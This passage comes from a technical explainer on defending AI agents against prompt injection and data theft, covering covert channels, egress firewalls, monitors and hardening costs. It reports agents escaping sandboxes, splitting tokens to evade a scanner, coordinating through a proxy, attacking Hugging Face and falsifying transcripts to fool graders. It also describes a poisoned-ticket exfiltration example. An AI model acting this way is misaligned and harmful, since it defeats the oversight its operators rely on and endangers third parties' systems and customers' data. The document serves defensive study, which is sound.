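Here $H(X)$ is the receiver's uncertainty about the hidden bit before the message arrives, and $H(X \mid Y)$ is the uncertainty afterward. The difference is 1 bit when the receiver always recovers a random bit correctly, and 0 when it does no better than guessing. The table shows how much the monitor reduced this capacity for text.

| Hidden channel | Reduction, default settings | Reduction, all stages active | Messages flagged by default |
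|---|---|---|---|
| Invisible characters, look-alike letters, order of data fields | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Spacing, punctuation, synonyms, encoded blocks | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Time between messages | Not applied | 100% | Not applied |

By default, the monitor detects the channels in the second row but still lets the data out. Metere chose this setting to avoid damaging legitimate messages, such as those containing carefully formatted tables. Closing the timing channel requires sending messages at fixed intervals, which makes users wait.

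The perfect scores cover only the hiding methods that Metere, who works for the company Enclawed, thought to include. Metere wrote both the attacks and the defense, and ran 20 trials per setting on each text channel. Metere acknowledges several gaps. A sender who makes larger color changes can get past the default image setting. The average brightness of an image can still carry up to 3 bits, because removing that channel completely would ruin the picture. A compromised program that holds a trusted signing key can sign anything. At least one bit can always leak, because the agent can choose whether to send a message.

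### How much can a choice of address carry?

A firewall can also limit a leak without detecting it, by restricting the agent's choices. Suppose a business customer has 16 parcels in transit, and the firewall permits the tracking page for each. An agent that has followed a planted instruction could signal to anyone who can read the courier's logs by choosing which page to request. If it picks among $k$ permitted addresses and makes $n$ requests, the sequence of choices carries at most

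$$n \log_2 k = 20 \times \log_2 16 = 20 \times 4 = 80 \text{ bits}$$

for 16 addresses and 20 requests. Letting the agent stop early adds less than a tenth of a bit. The fixed courier rule allowed about 195 bytes an hour, so a limit of 80 bits, or 10 bytes, per ticket is much tighter.

It is still too loose for some data. A 16-digit card number can be encoded in about 50 bits, since the last digit follows from the other 15, and a ten-digit phone number in about 33. With a limit of five requests, the choice of address carries at most 20 bits, which is too few to leak either number in full. When only one address is permitted, as on Anna's ticket, the choice of address carries no information, but the number of requests (zero, one or two) can still convey about 1.6 bits.

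Timing and request content can carry additional data. If an observer can distinguish eight different delays, the 19 gaps between 20 requests could carry another 57 bits. Any text that the agent may write freely, such as a search term, could carry far more. The firewall also has to count requests for each customer over a period longer than one ticket. Otherwise, an attacker who can file several tickets that lead to the same record could leak another 80 bits with each one.

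### Why narrowing and widening need different triggers

When a firewall only removes permissions, an attacker gains no new way to send data out, because every request it still allows was already allowed. At worst, the agent can't finish its work. That can be a real problem, since a stranger could deliberately write a ticket that triggers the strictest rules and stops the agent from answering. But the harm is visible, and an employee can answer the ticket instead.

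Automatic widening is more dangerous because an attacker may be able to trigger it. Suppose an attacker writes a ticket claiming that a different courier has the parcel and gives the address of its tracking site. If the firewall adds any site that the agent reports needing, the attacker can choose the destination. The firewall should instead look up the courier in the order database, which the ticket's text can't affect.

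Google uses a similar separation for the AI agent in its Chrome browser. A "gating function" decides which websites are relevant to the task, and the agent can't add another without the function's approval. The function does not receive untrusted web content, so the text on a malicious page cannot influence whether its site is included. SecurityWeek reports that the function also separates sites the agent may only read from those where it may act. For the support agent, the courier's site would be read-only.

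Rules learned from past behavior can also widen access without anyone deciding to widen it. *AgentGuardian* (2026) builds a graph of which tools may follow each other from records of earlier runs, and sets limits on each tool's inputs. One tool may directly follow another only if it did so in at least one harmless run.

The graph would not stop the theft of Anna's record. The poisoned ticket leads the agent to call `read_ticket`, `get_customer` and `send_email` in the same order as an ordinary reply, so the protection depends on the input limits. A graph of pairs may also permit a sequence that no past run contained. If one run went from a ticket to a customer record, and another went from a record to a web page, the graph permits a run that goes from a ticket to a record to a web page. If someone labels a run as harmless without noticing that it leaked data, the graph will also permit that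 leak.

Past behavior is a safer reason to remove permissions than to add them. The firewall could automatically stop allowing a website that no ticket has needed for six months, but a person should review any site that the learned rules would add.

### Temporary grants and the end of a session

Sometimes a task really does need more access. OpenAI recommends that the agent pause and request a decision in that case, and prefers time-limited grants to permanent ones. The employee's approval to open a courier case could create this grant:

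```
for ticket 5120:
    tool          open_case
    destination   the courier
    data          name and delivery address
    uses          1
    expires       after 10 minutes, or when the ticket closes
```

The limit on uses matters as much as the time limit, because an agent can make hundreds of requests in ten minutes. When the grant expires, any access it created must end too. A connection the agent opened in the ninth minute may stay open after the tenth unless the proxy closes it. A service may also keep accepting an access token it has already issued, so the token needs an equally short lifetime.

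When the employee closes the ticket, the firewall should cancel any remaining grants. The next ticket can start with the permissions in the table's first row, but only if the agent starts with an empty context. That context shouldn't include even a summary of the old conversation, because a planted instruction could survive in it. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) requires that anything a model writes after reading untrusted text stay untrusted until a procedure outside the model clears it. On the support desk, that procedure could be a few lines of code that reduce the agent's notes to one of four statuses, such as "late" or "lost", so that they carry at most 2 bits into the next session.

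Restrictions that end with the session would also miss an attack hidden in the agent's saved notes. *Trojan Hippo Bench* (2026), which tests attacks on agents' memory, describes a policy that gives each note the label of the session in which the agent wrote it. The paper proves that text planted in one session then cannot cause a leak in a later one, as long as the harness maintains the labels correctly. The policy is severe, because an email assistant that has read its inbox can no longer send email. A support desk could use a milder version, in which any session that reads a note from Anna's ticket comes under the restrictions that applied when the agent wrote the note.

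## How is a running agent monitored and stopped?

Egress rules that tighten after the agent reads a stranger's ticket depend on an accurate record of what the agent has read and done. The same record lets a monitor catch a theft that takes several steps and lets the company work out afterward what data left and who has it.

### Records from four places

When the support agent emails Anna Keller, the harness, the gateway, the network proxy and the operating system can each log part of what happened. Each log has the same gaps as the controls at that point, so only the harness records the conversation and only the operating system records which programs ran. The gateway logs the policy's decision and the person on whose behalf the agent called the tool, and the proxy logs the time and the amount of data sent.

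OpenAI's guide for companies recommends combining these sources, because an investigator needs to see the action, the state of the machine and the apparent purpose together. To link the records, the harness can assign an identifier to every run and every call, and send both identifiers to the gateway with each call. The proxy and the operating system don't receive those identifiers, but they can log which sandbox the traffic came from. If each run has its own sandbox, an investigator can find the run from the sandbox's name and the time. But investigators can't use the logs to tell two tickets apart if they share a sandbox, or many agents apart if they share one credential.

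One joined record for an email could look like this:

```json
{
  "time": "2026-10-05T09:14:32Z",
  "run": "run-83f1",
  "call": "call-4",
  "sandbox": "sbx-207",
  "employee": "emp-218",
  "agent": "support-agent v14",
  "task": "Answer ticket 5120",
  "tool": "send_email",
  "to": "<EMAIL_1>",
  "to_code": "9c41e7",
  "body": "<REMOVED, 412 characters>",
  "data_from": ["ticket 5120 (untrusted)", "customer 3381"],
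  "destination": "company mail server",
  "policy": "send_email v9",
  "decision": "ALLOW",
  "approved_by": null,
  "result": "accepted for delivery"
}
```

The fields cover the minimum in OpenAI's guide, including the person who started the work, the policy and the result. The decision and the result need separate fields because an attempt blocked by policy requires a different response from a sent email.

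The record leaves out the address and the text of the email. `to_code` is a short code that the logging software computes from the address and a secret key. The same address always gives the same code, so an investigator can find every email to one recipient without reading anyone's address. According to the guide, prompts and context help explain an action, but keeping them creates privacy obligations. A company that needs the full text can keep it in a separate store that few people can open.

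### A leak made of permitted calls

The record above looks like an ordinary reply. Suppose, though, that the company has added a tool called `update_customer` and lets the agent change contact details without approval, because customers often ask for this. A stranger writes a ticket in Anna's name, and the agent makes four calls:

1. `read_ticket` returns a message claiming that Anna has a new email address and would like a copy of her details.
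2. `get_customer` returns her record.
3. `update_customer` replaces the address on file with the stranger's.
4. `send_email` sends her details to the address on file.

Every call passes its own policy. The policy on `send_email` allows email only to the address on file, but by the fourth call that address is the stranger's.

A sequence rule takes earlier calls into account:

```
HOLD send_email(to, body) if:
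    "to" became this customer's address less than 7 days ago
    and the new address came from a ticket
    and nobody has confirmed it through the old address
```

The rule has to search the customer's history as well as the current run, because the stranger could otherwise change the address with one ticket and ask for the details with another. It will also hold some legitimate emails, since customers do change their addresses and then ask about a parcel. The rule covers only the one sequence that somebody thought of in advance.

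Another approach is to alert when an agent departs from its usual behavior, which requires no list of known attacks. If the support agent normally reads one customer record per ticket, a run that reads 40 deserves attention. However, a monitor that counts calls would miss the four-call theft, which reads one record and sends one email, as thousands of legitimate runs do. A new product or a postal strike could also change the agent's normal behavior overnight and cause false alarms.

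### A second model that reads the run

A monitoring model can review an agent's whole run and judge where it is heading. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) explains why OpenAI built such a monitor. The company had given some employees access to a model that could work by itself for very long periods. Earlier models usually stopped when they met a restriction, but this one often kept trying.

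In one case, employees told the agent to post its results only to Slack, but it followed its benchmark's instructions, which asked for a public submission on GitHub. It spent about an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, then posted the results publicly. In another case, a scanner detected an access token and blocked the agent, so the agent split the token into pieces that the scanner wouldn't detect. The rule about tokens failed, but a reviewer could have caught the agent without knowing the trick in advance, because it had written in its comments to the user that it was getting around the scanner.

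OpenAI paused access and added a monitor that follows the whole run. If the monitor finds signs that the agent is bypassing a restriction, it can pause the session and alert the user, who can resume the work after a false alarm. OpenAI tested the monitor by replaying a small set of situations in which the agent had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught "considerably more" of the misaligned actions than before, and OpenAI rated all the misses low severity, but it gives no counts. One miss was a command to kill every process the agent had permission to kill on its machine. That rating seems too low for this command, which did no damage only because it timed out.

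A reviewing model also has the weaknesses of any model that reads untrusted text, and its verdict depends on an accurate transcript. An agent that gains control of the software that runs its commands may be able to falsify what the harness records.

### Holding an action or reporting it

A monitor can hold an action until it has reached a verdict, or let the action run and raise an alert afterward. The difference in speed is large:

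| Check | When it acts | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Aegis, the rule-based checker | Before the call runs | 8.3 milliseconds (median) |
| OpenAI's monitor for internal coding agents | After the interaction ends | Review within 30 minutes |
| OpenAI's responders on July 19, 2026 | After an alert | 5 hours 34 minutes until they began stopping runs |

SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that the monitor covered tens of millions of runs in five months and that a faster monitor could eventually check actions before they happen.

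Thirty minutes is quick for a long coding session but too slow for the support agent, which might finish a ticket in under a minute. The short hold on outgoing mail that lets an employee cancel an approved message would also help here. If the hold lasts five minutes and a model needs two to review the run, the verdict arrives in time to cancel the message, so a late alert works almost as well as a block. This works for email, where a five-minute delay is acceptable, but not for a tool whose answer the agent needs before its next step.

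A false alarm does more harm when a check holds actions than when it reviews them afterward, because it leaves a customer waiting instead of just taking someone a few minutes to read.

### Five hundred false alarms a day

Suppose a company's agents make 100,000 tool calls a day, of which 10 are malicious. A monitor has 99% recall and wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless calls, which sounds excellent. If $\pi$ is the share of calls that are malicious, $r$ the recall and $f$ the false-positive rate, then

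$$\text{precision} = \frac{r\pi}{r\pi + f(1-\pi)} = \frac{9.9}{9.9 + 499.95} \approx 1.9\%$$

The monitor raises about 10 true alarms and 500 false ones a day. At five minutes each, reviewing them takes more than 42 hours, or the full working day of five people. Because about 98% of the alarms are false, the reviewers would probably begin to dismiss them without looking. Better recall can't fix this, because there are only 10 attacks to find. To make half the alarms real, the company would need a false-positive rate of about 0.01%, fifty times lower than the current rate.

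Staged review sends only the flagged calls to a slower, more careful check. In Anthropic's two-stage judge for Claude Code, the second stage cleared about 95% of the harmless calls that the first had flagged and kept about 96% of the data thefts. At those rates, a second stage here would leave about 24 false alarms and 9 or 10 real ones, raising precision to 29%. However, the calls that reach a second stage are the ones that are hard to classify, and a different first stage would pass on different hard calls, so these rates may not carry over.

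Grouping flags by run reduces false alarms much more when an alarm requires two flags instead of one. Suppose the 100,000 calls come from 10,000 runs of 10 calls each. If false flags fall at random, about 490 harmless runs contain at least one, so showing reviewers one alarm per run saves them almost no work. Only about 11 harmless runs would contain two or more by chance.

| Method | Real alarms | False alarms | Precision |
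|---|---|---|---|
| Every flagged call | 9.9 | 500 | 1.9% |
| Second stage added | 9.5 | 24 | 29% |
| Two flags in one run; two runs with five malicious calls each | 2 | 11 | 15% |
| Two flags in one run; ten runs with one malicious call each | 0.4 | 11 | 4% |

The monitor catches both attacks in the third row but misses nearly all attacks in the last row, because a run with one malicious call gets a second flag only by accident. The two-flag rule therefore works for attacks that take several suspicious steps but would miss a theft that needs only one suspicious email.

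False flags also cluster within runs. A run that handles encoded images might trigger the same faulty rule in all 10 calls. Raising one alarm per run would then save reviewers a lot of work, but the two-flag rule would let more false alarms through.

### The alerts before the Hugging Face attack

Better detection alone might not have prevented OpenAI's monitoring failure in July 2026. The company was using a benchmark called ExploitGym to test how well its models could exploit software flaws, and had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. The agents reached the internet through flaws in the package proxy that their sandboxes let them use, a self-hosted copy of Artifactory. According to OpenAI's technical report, they also used the proxy to leave messages for one another.

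The warnings began well before the attack:

- In late May, an internal team observed an agent using the improvised message board and some agents reaching the internet without permission.
- On June 27, a monitoring tool raised an alert about a port sweep, in which a program tries many network entrances in turn. Responders traced it to ExploitGym agents that were using the proxy as a message board and as a route through the network. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test.
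- On July 4, the agents' traffic made the proxy crash. Responders then found that agents had taken administrator control of it. They took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials, rebuilt the proxy and blocked the known routes. Cybersecurity tests resumed on July 7.
- Just after midnight on July 8 (UTC), agents reached the internet again, and between July 11 and 13 they broke into Hugging Face.

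The June 27 alert was correct, and responders understood much of what it meant. The report gives no reason for letting the test continue. A test of hacking skill produces a lot of activity that looks like hacking, so the staff may have thought the port sweep was normal for it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) gives the same account of the decision, based on OpenAI's report.

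Hugging Face discovered the break-in itself and announced it on July 16. OpenAI wrote to Hugging Face the next day, as a customer worried about its own data. On July 19, OpenAI's monitoring tool flagged unusual calls involving the proxy's accounts. The calls came from a later round of attacks on OpenAI's own systems. While investigating that alert, responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that agents had stored in an outside account. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials, and its own investigation had found the same outside account and the address of OpenAI's proxy. The two companies used these matches to establish on July 20 that they were investigating the same attack.

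In *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, Forlini (2026) concludes that OpenAI's monitoring was inadequate because the company learned of the breach only a week after it happened. OpenAI partly agrees. Its technical report says that some early signals "could have" led to an earlier response, and *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), which OpenAI published the same day, says that they should have led to one.

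### OpenAI's claims and the outside investigation

OpenAI argues that the safeguards in its commercial products would have made a large difference, and makes four claims:

- Its filters for dangerous cybersecurity requests would have flagged the agents' answers in the test.
- The instructions and harness from its products can cut attempts to compromise infrastructure by a factor of more than 100.
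- Its auto-review system, a second model that checks risky tool calls, would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run that OpenAI tested.
- Its current monitors, which read the model's written reasoning (its "chain of thought") as well as its actions, would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach. OpenAI had such monitors in July but did not run them on these tests.

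All four claims rest on experiments OpenAI ran after the incident, and it calls the second and third preliminary. It doesn't report how many runs it tested or how many false alarms the monitors raised. It had also tuned the monitors for its retrospective reviews to find the kinds of behavior seen in this incident, so catching that behavior in review was easier than catching a future incident would be. Even if the fourth claim is right, it matters less than it seems, because the alert on June 27 came two weeks before the breach and people decided to carry on.

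Outside researchers examined the agents' behavior but not these claims. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports six days of work at OpenAI for Redwood Research and METR, which evaluates AI models. The agreed scope excluded the safeguards, OpenAI's own investigation and its planned fixes. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models for the analysis, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from the text. CrowdStrike, a security company, validated OpenAI's main findings, but it was working for OpenAI, assisting its lawyers.

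Wijk and colleagues found that about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files through the proxy, and that about 700 of the agents took part in the attack. Such activity is hard to detect by monitoring each session separately, because OpenAI had set the agents up as separate runs. A reviewer who read one run would have seen an agent working on a hard task and making some odd requests to a package service. Grouping the runs' records by their shared service would have revealed the collaboration much sooner.

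The researchers also found that about 7% of the transcripts contained falsified commands or results. Many agents tried to convince the automated scorer that they had solved their tasks properly. The cases they found were small tests. OpenAI's report states that no tampering OpenAI observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately use. That is hard to reconcile with the altered results that Wijk and colleagues describe in the transcripts OpenAI gave them, unless OpenAI keeps a second set of logs. The steps that set up each deception remained visible in the transcript. The agents also made little effort to disguise their reasoning, which supports OpenAI's decision to monitor it.

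The investigation also shows how hard such monitoring is. The transcripts were so long that the researchers had to delegate most of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. Their automated search for falsified commands missed several cases, including one by the agent that had started the message board. They estimate they used about $400,000 of model time.

### What OpenAI promised to change

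OpenAI now requires chain-of-thought monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in training or testing. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after a monitor detects worrying activity. The most serious alerts page someone at any hour, and OpenAI expects the responders to pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This reverses the default of June 27, when the test continued because nobody saw a need to stop it.

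When OpenAI published its account on August 26, it was still developing other changes, including tools to halt every run of a given test at once and a system that ends a test if nobody answers the page. It also promised clearer rules on who may stop or restart a run. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* describes a two-week pause in some of the company's model training, during which OpenAI extended its monitoring to more systems.

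The new limits allow up to an hour between detection and a pause. On July 19, agents obtained 956 secrets, including some that belonged to the monitoring tool, from OpenAI's cloud storage for credentials within three hours of the alert. A pause within an hour would have prevented that theft, but agents that work faster would need a faster response.

### Stopping, revoking and closing

Ending an agent's process, revoking its credentials and blocking its access to a destination are separate actions. OpenAI's guide warns that ending a task may leave a token valid at another service, while revoking a credential does not stop work already under way.

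| Action | What it ends for the support agent | What can continue |
|---|---|---|
| Stop the process | Further steps in the run | Emails in the queue, programs the agent started elsewhere, tokens it has already obtained |
| Revoke the credentials | New requests that need them | The run itself, open connections, any credential the company doesn't know about |
| Close the destination | New traffic to that address | The run, its credentials, every other way out |

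Each gap appeared in the July incident. OpenAI's responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37 UTC on July 19. An agent had created an administrator account at 16:48, and the account remained until 00:55 the next morning, more than seven hours after the first runs stopped. Anyone with its password could have used it during that time.

Revocation had failed earlier. On July 13, agents stole the key the proxy used to sign its access tokens and left a copy in its storage. On July 19, agents running a different model found the copy and used it to make themselves a new administrator token. Canceling the old tokens one by one would not have prevented this while the key still worked.

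Closing a route had failed too, because the agents found another flaw in the proxy less than two days after OpenAI rebuilt it. On July 20, OpenAI removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created, disabled 311 storage areas they had used for messages, and at first denied all outbound traffic from the sandboxes. It later removed the proxy from that environment. By July 23, staff had reported every run of the model family behind the attack as shut down, but on July 29 they found and stopped one more version that they had missed.

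The mail server should first hold the support agent's outgoing messages, because a sent email is the one thing nobody can undo. The harness should then pause the run before anyone revokes the agent's credentials, since an agent that suddenly loses access may look for another way to finish its task. Pausing also preserves evidence that killing the process might destroy. The guide would let software take only limited, pre-approved steps like these and would leave unclear or serious cases to people.

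Someone then has to check that the steps worked. They can try the old token, search the gateway's log for later calls from the same run, and check the mail server's records of what it delivered. If the email to the stranger has already gone out, they can use its `to_code` to find out whether the same address received any other customer's details.

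## How are the controls combined and tested, and what do they cost?

Suppose the company has every control in place on its support desk when ticket 5120 arrives. The ticket asks about Anna Keller's parcel, PX48213, and a hidden sentence tells the agent to email her record to `parcels@example.net`. If everything works, the controls act in this order:

| Step | Control | Input | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
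| 1 | Sanitizer | The ticket's text and the employee's task | Delete the hidden sentence, keep the question |
| 2 | Adaptive egress firewall | The ticket number and the parcel number in the order database | Permit only the tracking page for PX48213 |
| 3 | Customer database | A request for customer 3381 | Allow, because the ticket belongs to that customer |
| 4 | Egress proxy | A request for the tracking page | Allow, because the address matches exactly |
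| 5 | Sanitizer | The courier's page | Pass it on unchanged |
| 6 | Redactor | An email saying that the parcel should arrive on Thursday | Pass it on unchanged |
| 7 | `send_email` policy | The recipient and the body | Allow |
| 8 | Mail server | The recipient | Accept, and hold the message for five minutes |
| 9 | Monitor | The record of the whole run | Raise no alarm, so the email goes out |

The agent never reads the hidden sentence, so the later controls have only an ordinary reply to check.

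### The same ticket with a control broken

If the sanitizer misses the sentence and the model follows it, the agent requests an email to `parcels@example.net` with Anna's record in the body.

1. The redactor receives the email. Its rules for `send_email` allow a parcel number and a delivery date, so it replaces Anna's phone number, home address and card number.
2. The `send_email` policy receives the altered call and denies it, because the recipient is not the address on file.
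3. The agent may respond to the refusal by putting the data in a web address. The egress proxy denies that request because the path contains more than the parcel number.
4. The monitor receives a record with two denied attempts to send customer data. It pauses the run, and the employee answers the ticket.

The recipient rule stops the theft. The redactor would have reduced the harm if the email had gone out, but it can miss a name or an address, while the rule only has to compare two email addresses.

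A different hidden sentence would get much further if it told the agent to write that the parcel is lost and that Anna should order again. That email goes to the right person and contains no link or private data, so the redactor, the policy and the mail server all pass it. Only the monitor could still catch the lie, by comparing the email with the courier's page before the five minutes are up. The company has two layers against this attack, the sanitizer and the monitor, and both are language models.

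If only the redactor fails, the poisoned ticket does no harm, because the sanitizer has already removed the sentence. If both fail, the email contains Anna's full record, but the recipient rule still blocks the email.

The redactor matters more when there is no attacker. Suppose the parcel really is lost, the employee approves a courier case, and the agent copies Anna's card number into the notes. If the redactor misses the number, the courier receives it. The employee approved only one call to one known company, which limits the harm to that disclosure. The approval also listed the data the agent could send, but the gateway can enforce the list only if it recognizes a card number. If the gateway uses the same detector as the redactor, it will miss the number too. Replacing the free-text notes with a menu of fixed reasons would keep card numbers out of them without any detector.

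### What to install first

Few companies can build all of this at once. A sensible order starts with the controls that don't have to interpret text:

1. Remove access that the job does not need, including other customers' records and any keys the agent holds.
2. Close every network route except the proxy, and keep its allowlist short.
3. Add fixed rules for tool calls, starting with the tools that send data or change records.
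4. Add redaction.
5. Add the sanitizer, model judges and the monitor.

Removing access and closing outbound routes limits attacks however they are worded, and it also limits mistakes. Redaction and model-based filters catch only what they recognize, so it helps if the other controls leave little for them to catch.

Brooker (2026) argues on his blog that safety measures inside an agent face a hard trade-off, because people want agents for their flexibility, but firm guarantees about an agent's behavior require limiting that flexibility. A boundary around the agent avoids some of this conflict by limiting what the agent can reach instead of how it works. Anthropic says a tight boundary lets people relax their oversight, and it offers a preconfigured container in which Claude Code can run without a person approving each action.

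NVIDIA divides its guidance for coding agents into mandatory and recommended controls. It has three mandatory ones:

- Block network access except to known-good destinations.
- Block file writes outside the agent's workspace.
- Block all writes to the agent's configuration files, wherever they are.

The six recommended controls are blocking reads outside the workspace, sandboxing the whole application, running the sandbox on its own virtual machine, requiring fresh approval for each exception, keeping secrets away from the agent, and rebuilding the sandbox regularly.

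Like the order above, this list puts closing the network early. It has no rules for individual business actions such as emails or refunds, because a coding agent's main danger is that it can run any program. The support agent has no file tools, so two of the three mandatory controls would do little for it beyond protecting the harness.

NVIDIA's ranking of secrets also looks too low given its own later tests. *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents* draws on six months of attacks by NVIDIA's security testers, mostly on agents that people use through chat. Network limits forced the testers to work through the agent itself, which was slower and less reliable, but they could often still get credentials because the agent revealed them in the chat. The post ranks access to the agent first, followed by sandboxing, network limits and secrets. Its advice on model judges comes last. The post gives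 no success rates, so the ranking rests on the testers' experience.

A third plan, in NVIDIA's *How to Govern Autonomous Agents in Enterprise AI Factories*, has two phases. In the first, the company gives each user a managed virtual machine with a login, default-deny network rules and central logs, and a person approves every action that changes a system. The second phase adds sandboxing, signed policies and a credential proxy. Human approval is a quick substitute for rules that nobody has written yet. On a support desk, however, an employee would have to approve every email, and people approve dangerous requests too readily for this to work for long.

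The order should also depend on the harm a company fears most. Network limits don't prevent a false statement in a reply to the right customer, so a company worried mainly about misleading emails might add the sanitizer before redaction.

### What hardening cost twelve coding agents

Restrictions that come early in this order also get in the way of honest work. Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026), in *Permission Denied*, measured how much. They ran 12 coding agents on the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of work on a computer's command line. Each agent tried every task three times under each of three sets of rules. Under the open rules, it had administrator ("root") rights and no restrictions. Under the non-root rules, it lost only those rights. The hardened rules restricted three areas:

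| Area | Hardened setting |
|---|---|
| Network | A proxy permits 205 domains that developers commonly use, plus the model provider. It always refuses private addresses and the cloud metadata service |
| Files | The agent can write only to its working folder, temporary folders, and its own cache and settings folders. It can still read files elsewhere |
| Privileges | The agent runs as an ordinary user, and no program it starts can gain extra rights |

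The next table shows the share of tasks completed and the change in model costs between the open and hardened rules.

| Agent | Open | Hardened | Change in cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol (Codex) | 83.9% | 74.2% | +29% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra (Codex) | 79.0% | 63.3% | +23% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna (Codex) | 71.9% | 53.9% | +16% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 (Claude Code) | 73.4% | 55.1% | +21% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (Claude Code) | 74.9% | 63.3% | +33% |
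| Claude Fable 5 (Claude Code) | 79.0% | 67.8% | +19% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Claude Code) | 77.5% | 65.2% | +35% |
| Kimi K3 (Terminus-2) | 72.3% | 54.7% | +47% |
| GLM-5.2 (Terminus-2) | 73.4% | 55.8% | +31% |
| Qwen3.7 Max (Terminus-2) | 56.9% | 40.4% | +34% |
| MiniMax M3 (Terminus-2) | 59.6% | 44.2% | +36% |
| Grok 4.5 (Grok Build) | 82.0% | 74.9% | +167% |

Every agent completed fewer tasks and cost more. Average completion across the 12 agents fell from about 74% to 61% when they lost root, and then only to 59% when the other restrictions were added. Network limits might reduce completion more if a company introduced them first, because tasks that had already failed for lack of root could not fail again.

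Seven tasks became impossible, most of them because they required writing to a protected folder. Completion on the other 82 fell from 72.5% to 65.1%. When agents failed, they mostly ran out of time or finished with a wrong answer, and rarely gave up early. The researchers read 200 hardened runs of GPT-5.6 Luna on two tasks where the median cost had roughly tripled. Nearly all the extra cost came from workarounds, such as building a blocked program from its source code.

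A company can predict much of this loss by replaying known solutions under the hardened rules, because an agent is likely to struggle where those solutions fail. Each task comes with a reference solution. On the 50 tasks where it still worked, completion barely changed, from 73.8% to 71.8%. On the 32 tasks that needed a new solution, completion fell from 70.3% to 54.5%.

Some of the measured loss came from the benchmark's graders. In one task, agents built a database program in the folder they were allowed to use, but the grader looked for it elsewhere and failed every attempt. With a corrected grader, 80.6% of those attempts passed.

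The agents also received only ordinary system errors, with no explanation of the rules. Summers and colleagues found that specific refusal messages greatly improved task completion, so explaining the restrictions might reduce the wasted work, though *Permission Denied* did not test this.

The paper counts denied actions, which are attempts that the rules stopped. Of 2,051 hardened runs with complete logs, 675 contained at least one. These runs had 5,800 denials, of which 5,250 involved the network. By a rough estimate, 62% of the network denials were repeat attempts to reach a destination that the proxy had already refused, though some may have been automatic retries by a package installer. InfoQ's *GitLab Warns That AI Agent Sandboxes Are Only as Secure as Their Network Access* (2026) suggests watching for repeated failures followed by a different approach. Honest agents often behaved that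 way in these tests, so such a monitor would raise many false alarms.

Davidovich and colleagues did not run any attacks, so their results measure the drawbacks of hardening but not how much it protects. Their rules are also looser than they sound, because the 205 domains include GitHub and Amazon's cloud, where anyone can open an account. The agents could also write to their own settings folders, which NVIDIA's mandatory controls forbid. Stricter rules would probably have greater drawbacks.

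### A sandbox that fails with only a warning

Before each agent run, Davidovich and colleagues tested whether every restriction was enforced. If a required test failed, they discarded the sandbox and started a new one.

GitLab's agent platform has a different default. It runs agent jobs, called flows, inside Anthropic's sandbox software. According to GitLab's *Remote execution environment sandbox*, if the software is missing or cannot create the sandbox, the flow runs anyway and a warning appears in the job log. The network rules then don't apply, so the flow can connect to anything its host machine can reach. Because the flow still does its work, a team that doesn't read its logs could go months without noticing.

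An administrator can turn on a setting that makes the job fail instead, and individual projects cannot turn it off. But the setting only checks for a command named `srt`. A project that supplies its own software image or setup script controls which program has that name, so GitLab warns that the check cannot guarantee isolation. The setup script is also a gap because it runs outside the sandbox with the access tokens of whoever started the flow, according to GitLab's security notes. For flows without a sandbox, GitLab recommends a firewall on the host, which works whether or not the sandbox starts.

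Other software stops by default. Octopus Deploy's *Claude Agent Step security and compliance* describes a deployment tool whose Claude step fails if it cannot set up the sandbox the user selected.

### Tests before the agent starts

A useful test tries the forbidden action itself instead of checking that a security program is installed. For the support desk, the company could run these from inside the sandbox:

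| Test | What to try | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Direct access | Open an unlisted site, contact the metadata service, look up an outside name, change a policy file | Every attempt fails |
| Child processes | Have a permitted program start another that ignores the proxy setting, then repeat the direct tests | Every attempt fails |
| Alternative routes | Connect by numeric address or on another port, ask each permitted service to fetch an outside page, repeat a refused action with a different tool | Every attempt fails |
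| Legitimate work | Load the tracking page for PX48213, send a test reply, save a temporary file | Every attempt succeeds |
| Broken controls | Switch off the sanitizer, the proxy and the policy service in turn | The agent stops each time |

The tests of legitimate work are there partly because a sandbox with a broken network connection would pass all the other tests. They also reveal rules that are too strict. GitLab's *Allow `/tmp` writes in the SRT sandbox for Duo Workflow* proposed making the standard temporary folder writable because language models tend to write there, and GitLab's documentation now lists that folder as writable.

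Testing alternative routes takes the most imagination. InfoQ describes attacks in which a coding agent stays inside its sandbox but changes a file that a trusted program outside later uses. The Cloud Security Alliance calls this a "trust handoff" flaw. The team can test for it by having the agent write a harmless command into each file that outside programs read, then checking that none of those programs runs it.

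How often to test depends on how quickly the rules can change. Davidovich and colleagues tested once per sandbox, which would miss a rule that stopped working during a task. NVIDIA's plan for managed workspaces calls for an automatic check before every action, which would have to be very fast. Neither schedule would find an unknown flaw in a permitted service, like the ones OpenAI's agents used to escape their sandbox.

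### What each layer of PRISM added

Passing these tests shows that each control is running, but not how much it contributes. *OpenClaw PRISM* (Li, 2026) compares versions of a defense for OpenClaw agents as layers are added. The simplest version uses text rules to look for suspicious phrases. The next adds a plugin with hooks at ten points in the agent's work. A later version adds a scanner that can send suspicious tool responses to a small language model, and the full version adds a proxy with fixed rules for tool calls. The test used 80 handwritten cases, 44 of them attacks.

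| Configuration | Attacks blocked | Harmless cases blocked | Median delay | 95th-percentile delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 0% | 0% | 0.002 ms | 0.007 ms |
| Text rules | 40.9% | 22.2% | 0.005 ms | 0.046 ms |
| Plugin | 45.5% | 19.4% | 0.083 ms | 0.583 ms |
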